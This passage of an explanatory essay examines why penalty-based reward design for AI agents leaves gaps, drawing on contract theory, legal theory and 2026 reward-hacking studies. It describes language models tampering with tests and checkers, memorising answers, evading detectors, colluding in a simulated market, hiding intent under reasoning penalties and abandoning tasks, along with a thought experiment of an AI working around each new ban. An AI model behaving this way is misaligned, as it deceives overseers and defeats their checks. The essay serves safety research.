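Here *B*₁ is what an hour on basic skills is worth to the school, *B*₂ is what an hour on creative thinking is worth, and *s* is how many hours of creative thinking each extra hour on basic skills displaces. Suppose *B*₁ is 10 and *s* is 0.5. If *B*₂ is 8, the best bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. If *B*₂ is 24, the best bonus is 10 − 12 = −2, so the school should discourage extra work on basic skills even though that work is useful. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, *s* is negative and the best bonus rises above 10.

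By similar reasoning, a penalty on one kind of damage can leave the owner worse off than no penalty. Suppose the owner loses 6 from the damage each time the robot crosses the lawn and 8 each time it crosses the flower bed. With no penalty, the robot crosses the lawn and the owner gains 10 − 6 = 4 from each delivery. With a penalty of 8 on the lawn alone, it crosses the bed and the owner gains only 9 − 8 = 1. The pavement would have been worth 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 4.8.

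In the extreme case where a job is worthless without some quality that nobody can measure, such as attention to detail, the best contract in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model pays a fixed wage. Contracts for home remodelling, for example, rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A fixed wage works because people do some work willingly, and a contractor who earns nothing extra for either measured or unmeasured work is content to divide the time as the customer asks.

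A reinforcement learner has no such goodwill. If its reward is the same whatever it does, every policy is equally good and it learns nothing. So the warning about distorted effort applies to learners too, but a fixed wage would not work for them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose a milder version for self-driving cars, where speed is easy to reward and cooperation with other drivers is not. A designer may have to reward speed less than would otherwise be best, so that a weak and unreliable reward for cooperation still has some effect.

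### Whether unforeseen events matter

The modern theory of incomplete contracts grew out of the question of why one firm would ever buy another instead of signing a contract with it, as the economist Oliver Hart recalled in his 2016 Nobel lecture. Sanford Grossman and Hart published an answer in 1986. *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Aghion and Holden, 2011) explains that their answer rests on the limits of foresight and on the fact that outsiders may be unable to verify what happened. When the contract doesn't say what to do, the owner has the authority to decide. In this theory, ownership should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most to the joint profit.

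Sometimes the best arrangement is to sell the firm to the worker, who then bears the consequences of every decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to giving an agent the true human reward. Since nobody can write that reward down, they suggest an approximation. A program that tags photographs on a social network could be rewarded for the network's size, advertising income and public reputation as well as for its tags. An offensive tag would then lower its reward even if nobody had listed the offence. This covers more harms than a list does, but only those that affect the company, and the signal is slow and noisy. If the delivery robot's reward depended on the sale price of the house, trampling one tulip would not visibly change it.

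Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, challenged the premise that unforeseen events matter at all. People who cannot describe future events may still be able to say how good or bad the outcomes could be for them and how likely each one is. They can base a contract on those values and fill in the physical details later. The difficulty is getting both parties to report the values truthfully.

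Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, sketches a procedure for this, illustrated here with invented numbers. A buyer and a seller agree to trade a product that does not exist yet, at a price that will rise with its value to the buyer. Both will know this value, but no court can check it. The buyer finds that the product is worth 100 but claims that it is worth 60. If the seller challenges the claim, the buyer must pay the seller a fine and then choose between taking nothing and buying the product for 80. A buyer who really valued the product at 60 would take nothing, so this buyer's choice to buy exposes the lie. If the challenge fails, the seller pays twice the fine, so sellers challenge only liars.

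*Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) replied with a model meant to put incomplete contracts on a rigorous footing. According to Maskin, the reply depends on renegotiation. The seller's double fine has to go to an outsider, because otherwise the buyer could profit by making a justified challenge fail. But when the fine falls due, the buyer and seller would both rather split the money than give it away. If the buyer expects a large share, lying becomes profitable again. In Hart and Moore's model, which has a vast number of possible states, such procedures do no better than having no contract.

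Maskin answers that a gamble can replace the fine. If a seller's challenge fails, the seller and buyer bet a large sum on a coin toss. The bet deters a seller who dislikes risk, but on average it pays the buyer nothing. Schmitz (2005) notes that economists also disagree about whether people can bind themselves not to renegotiate. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) later weakened the case for these procedures in *Subgame-perfect implementation under information perturbations*. They proved that the type of procedure Maskin's is based on no longer produces truthful reports once the parties have even tiny doubts about the state of the world.

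Much of this dispute disappears when one party is a reinforcement learner. The designer of a weakly strategic agent can change the reward without the agent's consent, so renegotiation is not an obstacle. The designer also does not need an elaborate procedure to make the agent tell the truth, because the agent makes no claims. The designer could inspect the garden after each trip and deduct the cost of any damage from the reward. This penalty covers the flower bed even if the designer never thought of it, and the designer has no reason to exaggerate the damage because the deduction earns them nothing.

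A simple form of Maskin and Tirole's idea therefore still holds: a designer can penalise a harm without foreseeing it, provided that someone can recognise it afterwards. But someone has to notice the damage and decide how much to penalise it, perhaps over a million training trips, and nobody will see the crushed bulbs until spring. For learners that don't bargain, the difficulty of verifying harm is thus a better reason to expect gaps in the penalties than the difficulty of foreseeing it.

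### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why an agent is likely to find the gaps in a list of penalties. It describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty of 100 for that. It turns to cocaine, and they penalise every prohibited drug. It then plans to invent a new drug, build a separate machine that administers heroin, pay people to administer it, and run advertisements for it. Each penalty seems to work until the AI thinks of something else. Finally, when it is too capable for anyone to correct, it considers altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

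Each penalty removes the acts that fit its description but leaves the original goal in place. If heroin is penalized, whatever made it score well also makes cocaine score well, so the best remaining option is often similar to the forbidden one. The programmers see good behaviour after each penalty because the AI doesn't yet have a better option, and they may mistake this for success.

Yudkowsky expects the problem under three conditions:

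- The agent searches for whatever serves its goal, so that when one route is closed the search can find another like it.
- The environment is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described every relevant alternative.
- The agent's goal does not fully capture what people value in that environment.

Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. A programmer who wants to keep an agent out of the central square can check every other square and confirm that none is equivalent. Chess is much richer but fails the third, because the rules define a win exactly and a program designed to win needs no patches. The delivery robot meets all three conditions once its garden has more than a handful of routes.

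The conditions make a close substitute likely but do not guarantee one. If crossing the flower bed had earned 5 instead of 9, the robot would have taken the pavement, which scores 5.4 at λ = 3 and 5.1 at λ = 4.5. Whether a patch leads to a harmful substitute depends on how the reward ranks the alternatives. The heroin story is a thought experiment, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often it occurs.

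In a comment on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximising a goal and penalising the bad solutions "looks totally doomed". He took this as a reason to expect sensible people to build something else. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was over whether advanced agents would maximise anything over a rich set of options. Designers who train agents with norm penalties do use the method Christiano criticised, though usually on a much smaller scale than in the story.

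### Listing what is allowed

Yudkowsky recommends letting an AI act only within approved categories of behaviour, instead of allowing everything not on a list of prohibitions. If the designer forgets to approve a category, the agent is less useful but not more dangerous. For example, a designer could let the robot choose only between taking the pavement and staying at home. The robot would then take the pavement, even if the designer had never thought to prohibit crossing the flower bed.

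Suppose that flooding closes the pavement on one day in ten, and that a gravel drive, which nobody put on the allowed list, would be a harmless detour worth 5. Over 100 days, the robot with the allowed list makes 90 deliveries, each worth 4.8 to the owner after accidental damage, for a total of 432. It stays at home on the other ten days and forgoes 50. A robot forbidden only to cross the lawn tramples the flower bed every day, and its deliveries are worth 100 in total. The allowed list is better here, but the result depends on how much harm the missing prohibition allows. If the damage to the bed were 3 instead of 8, the robot with the list of prohibitions would earn 600, and the allowed list would be too cautious.

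In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employment, an employer should restrict outside activities most when the work itself is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom during working hours than an official on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work. By the same reasoning, a list of allowed actions suits a learner whose harmful side effects are hard to detect and whose useful actions are few, but it suits a general assistant badly, because people want to use one for tasks that nobody anticipated.

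Allowed categories also have gaps. "Use the pavement" permits the robot to run over a child's chalk drawing or block a wheelchair. A narrower description would exclude these cases, but each time the description is narrowed, it also excludes some useful behaviour. A list that lets a coding agent run any script permits almost everything a computer can do.

### External structure and the purpose of a rule

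Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom, which form their external structure, supply terms that the parties never wrote. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward includes no penalty for breaking vases. A human worker whose contract also leaves out vases walks around it, knowing that under law and custom, breaking it could lead to a bill, dismissal, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience.

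A fixed rule against breaking vases would not replace this structure. If the boxes contain medical supplies for badly injured patients, the worker may reasonably leave a broken vase behind. If those patients hold the vase sacred, leaving it may no longer be reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that a robust agent must be able to predict what a community would condemn and treat that condemnation as a penalty. Such an agent would learn what norms are for. External structure can also work through a third party who judges the agent's conduct, as courts do with people.

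The best-known illustration of what such a judge has to decide is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed it in a 1958 essay and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The rule plainly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart held that general words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, and he called this feature of rules their open texture. The legal scholar Lon Fuller objected that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. He gave the example of veterans who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should apply to it.

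Hart traced open texture to two limits on lawmakers. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are partly unsettled. Those who banned vehicles had decided that quiet matters more than driving, but had not considered whether it matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. This second limit conflicts with Maskin and Tirole's assumption that people can forecast how much they will value each outcome, since Hart's lawmakers don't know how they will weigh quiet against the toy car until the case arises. If Hart is right, even a complete list of possible events would not yield a complete list of penalties.

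Tax authorities face professionals who search for gaps in the law. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), an American taxpayer had created a company, moved shares into it and dissolved it within days to receive the shares at a lower tax rate. She had followed the wording of the law on corporate reorganisations, but the US Supreme Court ruled against her because the transaction was not the kind of reorganisation the law was meant to cover.

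Several countries have since passed general anti-avoidance rules, which let the authorities cancel a tax advantage that complies with the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. The United Kingdom's rule, enacted in 2013, applies to arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose and that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Because such a rule needs no list of schemes, it can cover a near-equivalent act or an engineered exception that its drafters did not foresee.

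Under a general anti-avoidance rule, taxpayers can no longer be sure from the wording of the law alone what is lawful. Governments and courts reduce this uncertainty by narrowing the rule. The British tax authorities must ask an independent panel for its opinion before they apply their rule. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2005 that when abuse is unclear, the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt. These safeguards protect honest people but also let some avoidance through.

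An unpredictable judge would have a similar effect on the delivery robot. Suppose a human inspector checks the garden after every trip and imposes a penalty of 8 for any damage. If the inspector makes no mistakes, the robot takes the pavement. Now suppose the inspector also penalises some harmless pavement trips by mistake. If this happens on more than 37.5% of them, the pavement's average score falls below the lawn's 2, and the robot goes back to crossing the lawn because following the norm no longer protects it well enough from the penalty. Unlike taxpayers, who can read the panel's opinions to learn where the limits lie, an ordinary reinforcement learner receives only a number.

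### Institutions for language-model agents

Some researchers now want to build external structure for AI agents directly. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) proposes institutions that work like property rights, which make theft more expensive than trade without making anyone less greedy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the agent itself to anticipate a community's judgement, but this approach only requires the agent to respond to incentives.

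In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products over many rounds. Each round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Economists call this a Cournot market. One firm could make the first product more cheaply, and the other firm could make the second more cheaply. The firms could therefore collude without communicating if each took over one product and left the other to its rival.

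The researchers compared three conditions, running each 90 times across six pairings of models. In the first, the firms simply pursued profit. In the second, their instructions also prohibited them from colluding, dividing the market or restricting output. In the third, a program monitored the public market data for signs such as high concentration. It issued a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and as a last resort a temporary suspension. Firms that changed course could regain good standing. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4.

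| Condition | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written prohibition had little effect on average, and with two copies of GPT-5 Mini the grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions lowered the grade in all six pairings through frequent use. There were 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction. The design requires that the chance of a sanction multiplied by its cost be at least as large as the gain from colluding. If dividing the market brings in an extra 300 and the program catches it half the time, the sanction has to cost at least 600.

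This is good evidence that consequences can restrain such agents where instructions fail. It is weaker evidence that an institution can protect a norm's purpose, because the program applied fixed thresholds and did not judge what the firms were doing. It monitored concentration and specialisation, and the researchers graded collusion by the same two quantities, which depend only on proportions. If the two firms had each cut all their output by a fifth, prices would have risen and neither measure would have changed. Another of the program's signals, which flags firms that change output in the same direction at once, might have detected the cut, but the higher prices would not have affected the collusion grade.

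A companion paper by many of the same researchers, also titled *Institutional AI* (2026), argues that the institution should be separate from the agent's code, because a capable agent could fake signs of good intentions. This separation protects the rules from tampering but does not make them complete. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game the thresholds. They propose searching the rules for loopholes and publishing a revised version whenever they find one.

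## The view that penalties can be patched as loopholes appear

Even if every list of penalties has gaps, a designer may be able to find and close each gap before it does much harm. Cursor did this when it turned Composer's broken tool calls into negative examples. On this view, a designer needs a way to notice exploits quickly, not a complete list of penalties.

Suppose the delivery robot makes one trip a day and has just switched from the lawn to the flower bed. The owner gains 1 from each trip across the bed but would gain 4.8 from the pavement, and so loses 3.8 a day. If the owner inspects the garden every week, the loss is at most 26.6 before the bed goes on the list. If nobody notices for a year, the loss is almost 1,400. If the problem shows up while the robot is still training in a simulated garden, no real flowers are damaged. The argument for patching is weakest for harm that nobody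 notices or that nobody can undo.

### From exploit to penalty

The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Train the agent for a while on the current reward.
2. Inspect a sample of its recent behaviour, especially whatever earned high rewards.
3. Describe any bad pattern precisely enough for software to recognise it.
4. Add a penalty for the pattern, or change the size of an existing one, and resume training.

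Some patterns are too varied for a simple test like contact with the lawn. Designers then use a detector, a program that scores how much a piece of behaviour looks like an exploit, often from 0 to 1. The score takes the place of the violation in the penalty formula:

reward = task reward − λ × detector score

If passing a test earns 1 and the penalty is the detector's score multiplied by λ = 2, an exploit that the detector scores at 0.9 earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. An honest solution scored at 0.05 earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, losing 0.1 because the detector is uncertain.

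Software can also adjust λ during training. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets a ceiling on how much hacking to tolerate. When measured hacking exceeds the ceiling, λ rises in proportion to the excess, and when it drops below, λ falls. The designer doesn't have to search for a good value, but this method changes only the size of the penalty. Suppose only the lawn is on the robot's list, and the ceiling is one lawn crossing in ten trips. λ would then hover around 1, where the lawn and the flower bed score the same. The robot would cross the lawn on about a tenth of its trips and trample the bed on the rest.

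Developers can look for gaps before the main training starts, too. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the training of a language model, describes an agent that searched for exploits in the model's coding exercises. It found many that the developers had not seen in training and that their clean-up procedures did not cover. The developers continued the search until the agent could find no more, though a different agent might have found others. *SimHack* (2026) describes a way to predict, from a few earlier training runs, when exploits will make up at least half of a model's attempts. Using these predictions to choose training problems delayed hacking, which would give a designer more time to respond.

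### A penalty for tampering with the test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty for exploits they already knew about. A language model receives several numbers and has to combine them with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. One file contains the puzzle and its answer, and another contains the program that checks the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or disabling the checker.

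The model first learned from about 15,600 worked examples by a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for passing the check. By the end, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated on more than 96% of puzzles.

In another set of runs, an honest solution earned 1, a cheat earned 1 − *p* and a failure earned 0, with *p* set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The penalties brought cheating below 20%, and the share of puzzles solved honestly kept rising. This is a little surprising, because even at *p* = 0.75 a cheat earns 0.25, so cheating is still the best choice on a puzzle the model cannot solve. The training method probably helped. It compares eight attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so if one attempt succeeds honestly and the other seven cheat, only the honest one is reinforced.

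Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from two public collections, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. They measured how often the models had cheated in solutions that passed the visible tests. This rate fell as the training penalty increased. On HumanEval it dropped from 38% to 15%, and on LeetCodeDataset it dropped from 14% to 3%.

Cheating on HumanEval took forms that the penalty did not cover, such as returning memorised answers to the visible tests, yet the penalty still reduced it. This is encouraging for anyone who expects each patch to produce a near-equivalent exploit. However, the model was not training on these problems, so it was not rewarded for finding a substitute. The original model's cheating rate on HumanEval was only 3%, so the penalty removed much, but not all, of the damage.

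Removing the cheating examples before training worked better still. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model honestly solved about 78% of puzzles, the best result of any method. Written prohibitions did worse. The stricter of the two the researchers tried suppressed cheating, but honest solutions also fell to zero.

### Penalties written during training

Khalifa and colleagues knew in advance what to penalise. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead automated the search for exploits with a method called Dynalize, described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained one language model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient and another to write short stories. Neither task has a right answer that a program can check, so the reward came from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two responses people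 would prefer.

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, marked to show which ones the reward model favoured. It looks for bad habits among the favoured responses and may write one new penalty. Another check discards the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it. A smaller model then compares every response with the current list, and the reward becomes

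reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty leaves the list when no sampled response triggers it any longer. Training continues while all this happens in the background.

Over 200 steps, the system wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. The table compares training with and without them on two outside benchmarks. The counselling scale runs from 1 to 6 and the writing scale from 0 to 100. "Late" is the average over steps 150 to 200.

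| Reward used in training | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Writing, best | Writing, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Reward model and evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality declined. Eventually, about 60% of the counsellor's replies started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. By the end, the average counselling reply showed more than four of the listed habits, compared with fewer than two when penalties were used.

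The most common habits became rarer but did not disappear, and some seem to have come back in another form. At step 25, the system penalised the counsellor for padding a simple exercise with scientific explanation the patient had not asked for. It added new penalties for much the same habit at steps 57, 102, 162 and 177. The model may have moved each time to the nearest unblocked strategy, or the system may have described one persistent habit in new words without detecting the duplication.

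The list also gives little sign that the counselling exploits were running out. Eleven of the counselling penalties date from the first hundred steps and nine from the second hundred, compared with eleven and four for stories. These counts are only a rough guide, since a model asked to look for faults will tend to find some.

### Strong and weak penalties

A written list works for habits that a reader can name. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a detector to recognise programming shortcuts, such as printing the expected answers to the visible tests without solving the problem. The detector is a small classifier that reads the language model's internal states while the model writes code. Its training examples include failed shortcuts as well as successful ones, because designers want to discourage failed attempts to cheat too.

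The researchers subtracted λ times the detector's score from a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests. The table shows results on 60 new problems after training on a mix of sound problems and problems with a deliberately wrong test that only a shortcut could pass. The last column counts honest solutions that also passed hidden tests.

| Penalty weight λ | Cheating, share of passing solutions | Honest passes, share of attempts | Honest and correct, share of attempts |
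|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% | 15.6% |

The weak penalty failed even though the detector recognised the shortcuts. At λ = 0.5, a typical successful shortcut had a detector score of 0.88 and so earned a reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, while a typical failure earned about −0.08. Cheating was still clearly the best choice on problems that no honest solution could pass. At λ = 10, a shortcut with the same score would earn −7.8.

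Longer training did not stop the cheating under the weakest penalty (λ = 0.5). Between steps 140 and 240, about 95% of passing solutions involved cheating. At λ = 1, cheating eventually fell to zero, although a detected shortcut still earned slightly more reward than a failure.

These rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary use, because the instructions explicitly permitted shortcuts. The model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts when the instructions were neutral and it could not change the test files.

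A strong penalty still fails if the agent learns to evade the detector. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents against a detector that relied on the surface wording of the code. In the second half of a 240-step run, the detector missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, and cheating rose to 46% of passing solutions in training. Agents did not evade a detector that used more of the code's features. Over roughly the same period, only 1.2% of their passing solutions to new problems were cheats.

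### Detectors that stop working during training

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against this approach. They trained a small language model on programming problems in which it could overwrite the tests. They penalised it using either a classifier that read its internal states or a larger language model that judged its answers. Both detectors were accurate before training, but most runs still ended in hacking.

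The pattern of a detector's mistakes mattered more than their number. The researchers simulated detectors that gave the wrong verdict at random on 10% or 30% of answers. These did at least as well as the real detectors, because an agent cannot learn to exploit random errors.

The rewards help explain this. Passing the tests earned 3, code that ran earned another 0.5, and a detected hack lost 3. If the detector catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average, given the model's 35% success rate and some false alarms. Hacking earns more than honest work once the detector catches less than 75% of hacks. The simulated detector erred on only 10% of answers, so it stays above that level, but a real detector can drop below it as the agent learns which hacks it misses.

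Light penalties had no effect, while heavier ones suppressed more hacking but also gave the agent more reason to try to influence its detector score. With the heaviest penalty, which was scaled to that score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Easier problems reduced hacking because they make honest attempts more rewarding. Without any detector, every run on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easy ones.

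Jiang and colleagues probably had more success because they trained their detector on the same kinds of shortcuts, taken by the same model, that the penalty later had to catch. Wong and colleagues trained theirs on other material, but when they instead let three runs hack, trained a detector on the results and repeated those runs, no hacking broke out. This supports patching, but only for an exploit the designer has already seen. In new runs, hacking stayed low, but the model's internal states shifted in ways that lowered the detector's scores.

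Wong and colleagues used these lessons to build better penalties for two other tasks. In medical chat, hacking meant agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and the new penalties reduced it to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In short biographies, hacking meant inventing facts. An improved language-model judge suppressed it, but an improved classifier reduced it only slightly. The researchers concluded that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance somewhat. They tested one small model, so their results don't show whether more capable learners evade detectors more easily.

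### What a low cheating rate can hide

When a detector reports less cheating, the agent may be working honestly, evading the detector or doing nothing. To tell these apart, researchers need a measure of success that the agent is not training against.

Countdown-Code has the best check on solutions, because arithmetic determines whether an answer is right. The rise in honest solutions was therefore real. On the other programming problems, a language model labeled which solutions had cheated, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with people's.

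Jiang and colleagues checked attempts with hidden tests and a separate language model as judge. Strong penalties nearly tripled the share of attempts that were honest and correct, so the agents had not simply learned to hide their shortcuts. But many attempts that passed honestly failed the hidden tests, because code written without shortcuts can still have bugs.

The same study includes a case of task avoidance. A rival detector read the model's internal states after the model was asked whether it had answered truthfully. At λ = 10, this detector's mistakes reduced the reward for honest passing solutions by an average of about 2, twice the reward for passing. By step 360, cheating had fallen to zero, but 90% of attempts contained no solution and only 2.2% were honest passes. Judged by the cheating rate alone, the penalty would have looked perfect. After the researchers retrained this detector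 on more complete labels, the collapse did not recur.

Baldo and colleagues had to rely on language models to judge quality. Their main judge was also the model that wrote the penalties, so they had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. The penalties raised the ratings from all three. The score for natural, unformulaic replies rose the most, from 2.52 to 3.66, while the score for clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. The penalties mostly targeted formulaic habits, so the evidence is stronger for better style than for better counselling.

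A second detector can catch gaming that the first one misses, provided the two have different weaknesses. When agents learned to evade the surface-wording detector, HackTrace's own detector, which was not used to train them, still flagged 96% of their shortcuts. But Wong and colleagues found that as the model learned to fool one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three others fell by 30% to 34%, although the model had never trained against them.

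Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model's visible reasoning can hide bad intent without removing it.

### Knowing the right answer

If a designer can check the true outcome of every attempt, they can reward that outcome directly and have no proxy to patch. In Countdown-Code, setting *p* to 1 would do this, since a cheat would then earn nothing, like any other failure. The formula for the smaller penalties also used the true answer. Khalifa and colleagues point out that this wasn't strictly necessary, because every cheat in this environment changes a file. Software can detect that by comparing the files before and after. The environment, like Osei's cleaning grid, is small enough that a designer could list every exploit.

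HackTrace doesn't use correct answers while the agent trains, but its designers needed them to build the detector. They fitted it to about 133,000 labelled attempts, and the language model that supplied most of the labels could see how each solution did on the hidden tests. This tradeoff is reasonable if one detector can be used for many training runs.

Dynalize relies on a language model to identify flaws, instead of comparing replies with a right answer. If the model that writes the penalties shares a bias with the reward model, its penalties will not cover that bias. The model may also penalise something useful. For example, one counselling penalty applies to replies that introduce an observation with phrases like "tell me if this misses the mark", which some patients might appreciate.

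### When the tasks change

Patches made for one set of tasks may not work on another. Jiang and colleagues measured how well their detectors ranked shortcuts above honest work, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A version trained mostly on tampering with tests scored 0.990 on new examples of tampering but only 0.671 on programs with memorised answers. Adding examples of memorised answers raised the score on those programs to 0.997. On a different collection of programming tasks, one version scored 0.917, while another that had done better on the original problems scored 0.634.

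Some defences do carry over from one kind of task to another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find weaknesses in a reward model and another to detect the resulting exploits. A detector trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on others. But exploits also carried over, and a model that had learned to game programming tasks became more inclined to flatter users, although it received no reward for flattery.

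Designers can also change the reward itself. Baldo and colleagues tried to remove the need for penalties by teaching their counselling reward model about the habits they had found. They added about 15,000 comparisons between good replies and replies with those habits to the original 30,000, then used the new reward model to train a new counsellor. Quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. When they ran Dynalize with the new reward model, it produced 15 penalties, most for habits not on the first list.

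## The view that agents must learn what a norm is for

A patch describes an act but not why the designer objects to it, so it gives the agent little guidance when the tasks change. Some researchers therefore want agents to learn a norm's purpose and apply it to acts that nobody has listed.

### The spirit of a norm

In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz (2023), who study how people and robots interact, use "spirit" to mean the often unstated criteria people rely on to follow a norm as circumstances change. A driver who knows why traffic lights exist will not wait forever at a light stuck on red, and will drive through a red light if a police officer waves them on.

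In one of their scenarios, from Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waiting for a traffic light stood in a curb cut, the ramp between pavement and road, and blocked a person in a wheelchair who was trying to get across. The robot was following the sensible norm of crossing only when the light allows it. But the spirit of that norm includes keeping out of the way of someone who has no other path. A robot penalised only for crossing on red would have received no penalty for standing there.

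Another scenario is set in a grocery store, where a robot looks for spills. Arnold and Scheutz describe three difficulties:

- Norms can compete, as when a fire alarm goes off and the robot has to choose between cleaning and clearing the aisle.
- Norms have boundaries, so the robot might be expected to clean the shopping area but not the space beyond the tills.
- Norms serve unstated purposes such as fairness. If staff let one customer jump the queue, others will see this and may expect the same treatment.

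They also imagine the robot encountering an unfamiliar kind of spill that makes the floor unsafe. A manager tells the robot to clean another aisle because this one is dangerous. The robot has no time to learn this by trial and error, so it needs to be able to understand the reason and act on it.

People often obey the letter of a norm and miss its spirit. A shopper brings twelve giant crates to a checkout limited to twelve items. A host puts out a plate of cookies with a sign that reads "Take One", then takes back the plate with everything left on it. Others usually respond to such conduct with a sigh or rolled eyes rather than a fine, so a learner gets only weak feedback.

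### Why examples of behaviour may not be enough

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain what people do. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that it can recover norms. Suppose the delivery robot watches a neighbour carry parcels for a month, and the neighbour always keeps to the pavement. The neighbour may be obeying a ban on crossing the lawn or just keeping their shoes dry. If the neighbour crosses the lawn once, crossing may be allowed, or the neighbour may have broken the rule without being caught.

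An agent that copies people well can still go wrong in a new situation. In another of their examples, a distracted pedestrian steps in front of a truck, and the right response is to push the pedestrian out of the way. An agent that has learned from ordinary behaviour has rarely seen anyone push another person, and never for this reason, so it has no incentive to push the pedestrian.

More examples might not help, because the situations in which a norm applies may have no visible feature in common. People ask for directions in hotel lobbies, on pavements and by text message. These cases are alike in that one person wants to know the way and another may be able to tell them. Arnold and Scheutz also doubt that human ratings of an agent's behaviour would solve the problem. They ask how many rated examples it would take to convey a request such as "show her some respect", and point out that raters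 may disagree about hard cases.

They propose that an agent learn in four steps:

1. Recognise which kind of social situation it is in.
2. Learn the norms for that situation in an explicit form.
3. Decide which of those norms to follow when they conflict.
4. Find the best way to reach its goals within them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle the last step, but they describe the first three as open problems. Stating norms explicitly has a practical advantage, which *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* also emphasises. An agent with explicit norms can cite them when it explains what it did, even if they conflicted, whereas an agent that has learned only which action to choose has none to cite.

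Arnold and Scheutz support their argument with examples rather than experiments. The argument is strongest against agents that learn only by watching others. Language models also learn from text in which people give reasons, make excuses and argue about exceptions, so they have evidence of a norm's purpose that a robot watching its neighbour lacks.

### Learning from patches

A designer's past patches also give an agent evidence of a norm's purpose. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a cleaning robot that rushes about and breaks a white vase. Its designer forbids breaking white vases, and the robot then breaks a blue one. After several more patches for other colours, the robot could learn what they were all meant to prevent instead of waiting for the next one. Armstrong hoped that an agent with enough varied examples could work out restrictions very different from any it had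 been given, such as a ban on imprisoning small children.

If an agent doesn't learn what a norm is for, patching the norm can open new loopholes. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko helped design fleets for a naval wargame. It found that damaged warships could swap places with fuel ships at the rear, and the organisers changed the rules to make this slower. Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One allowed a damaged ship to sink itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

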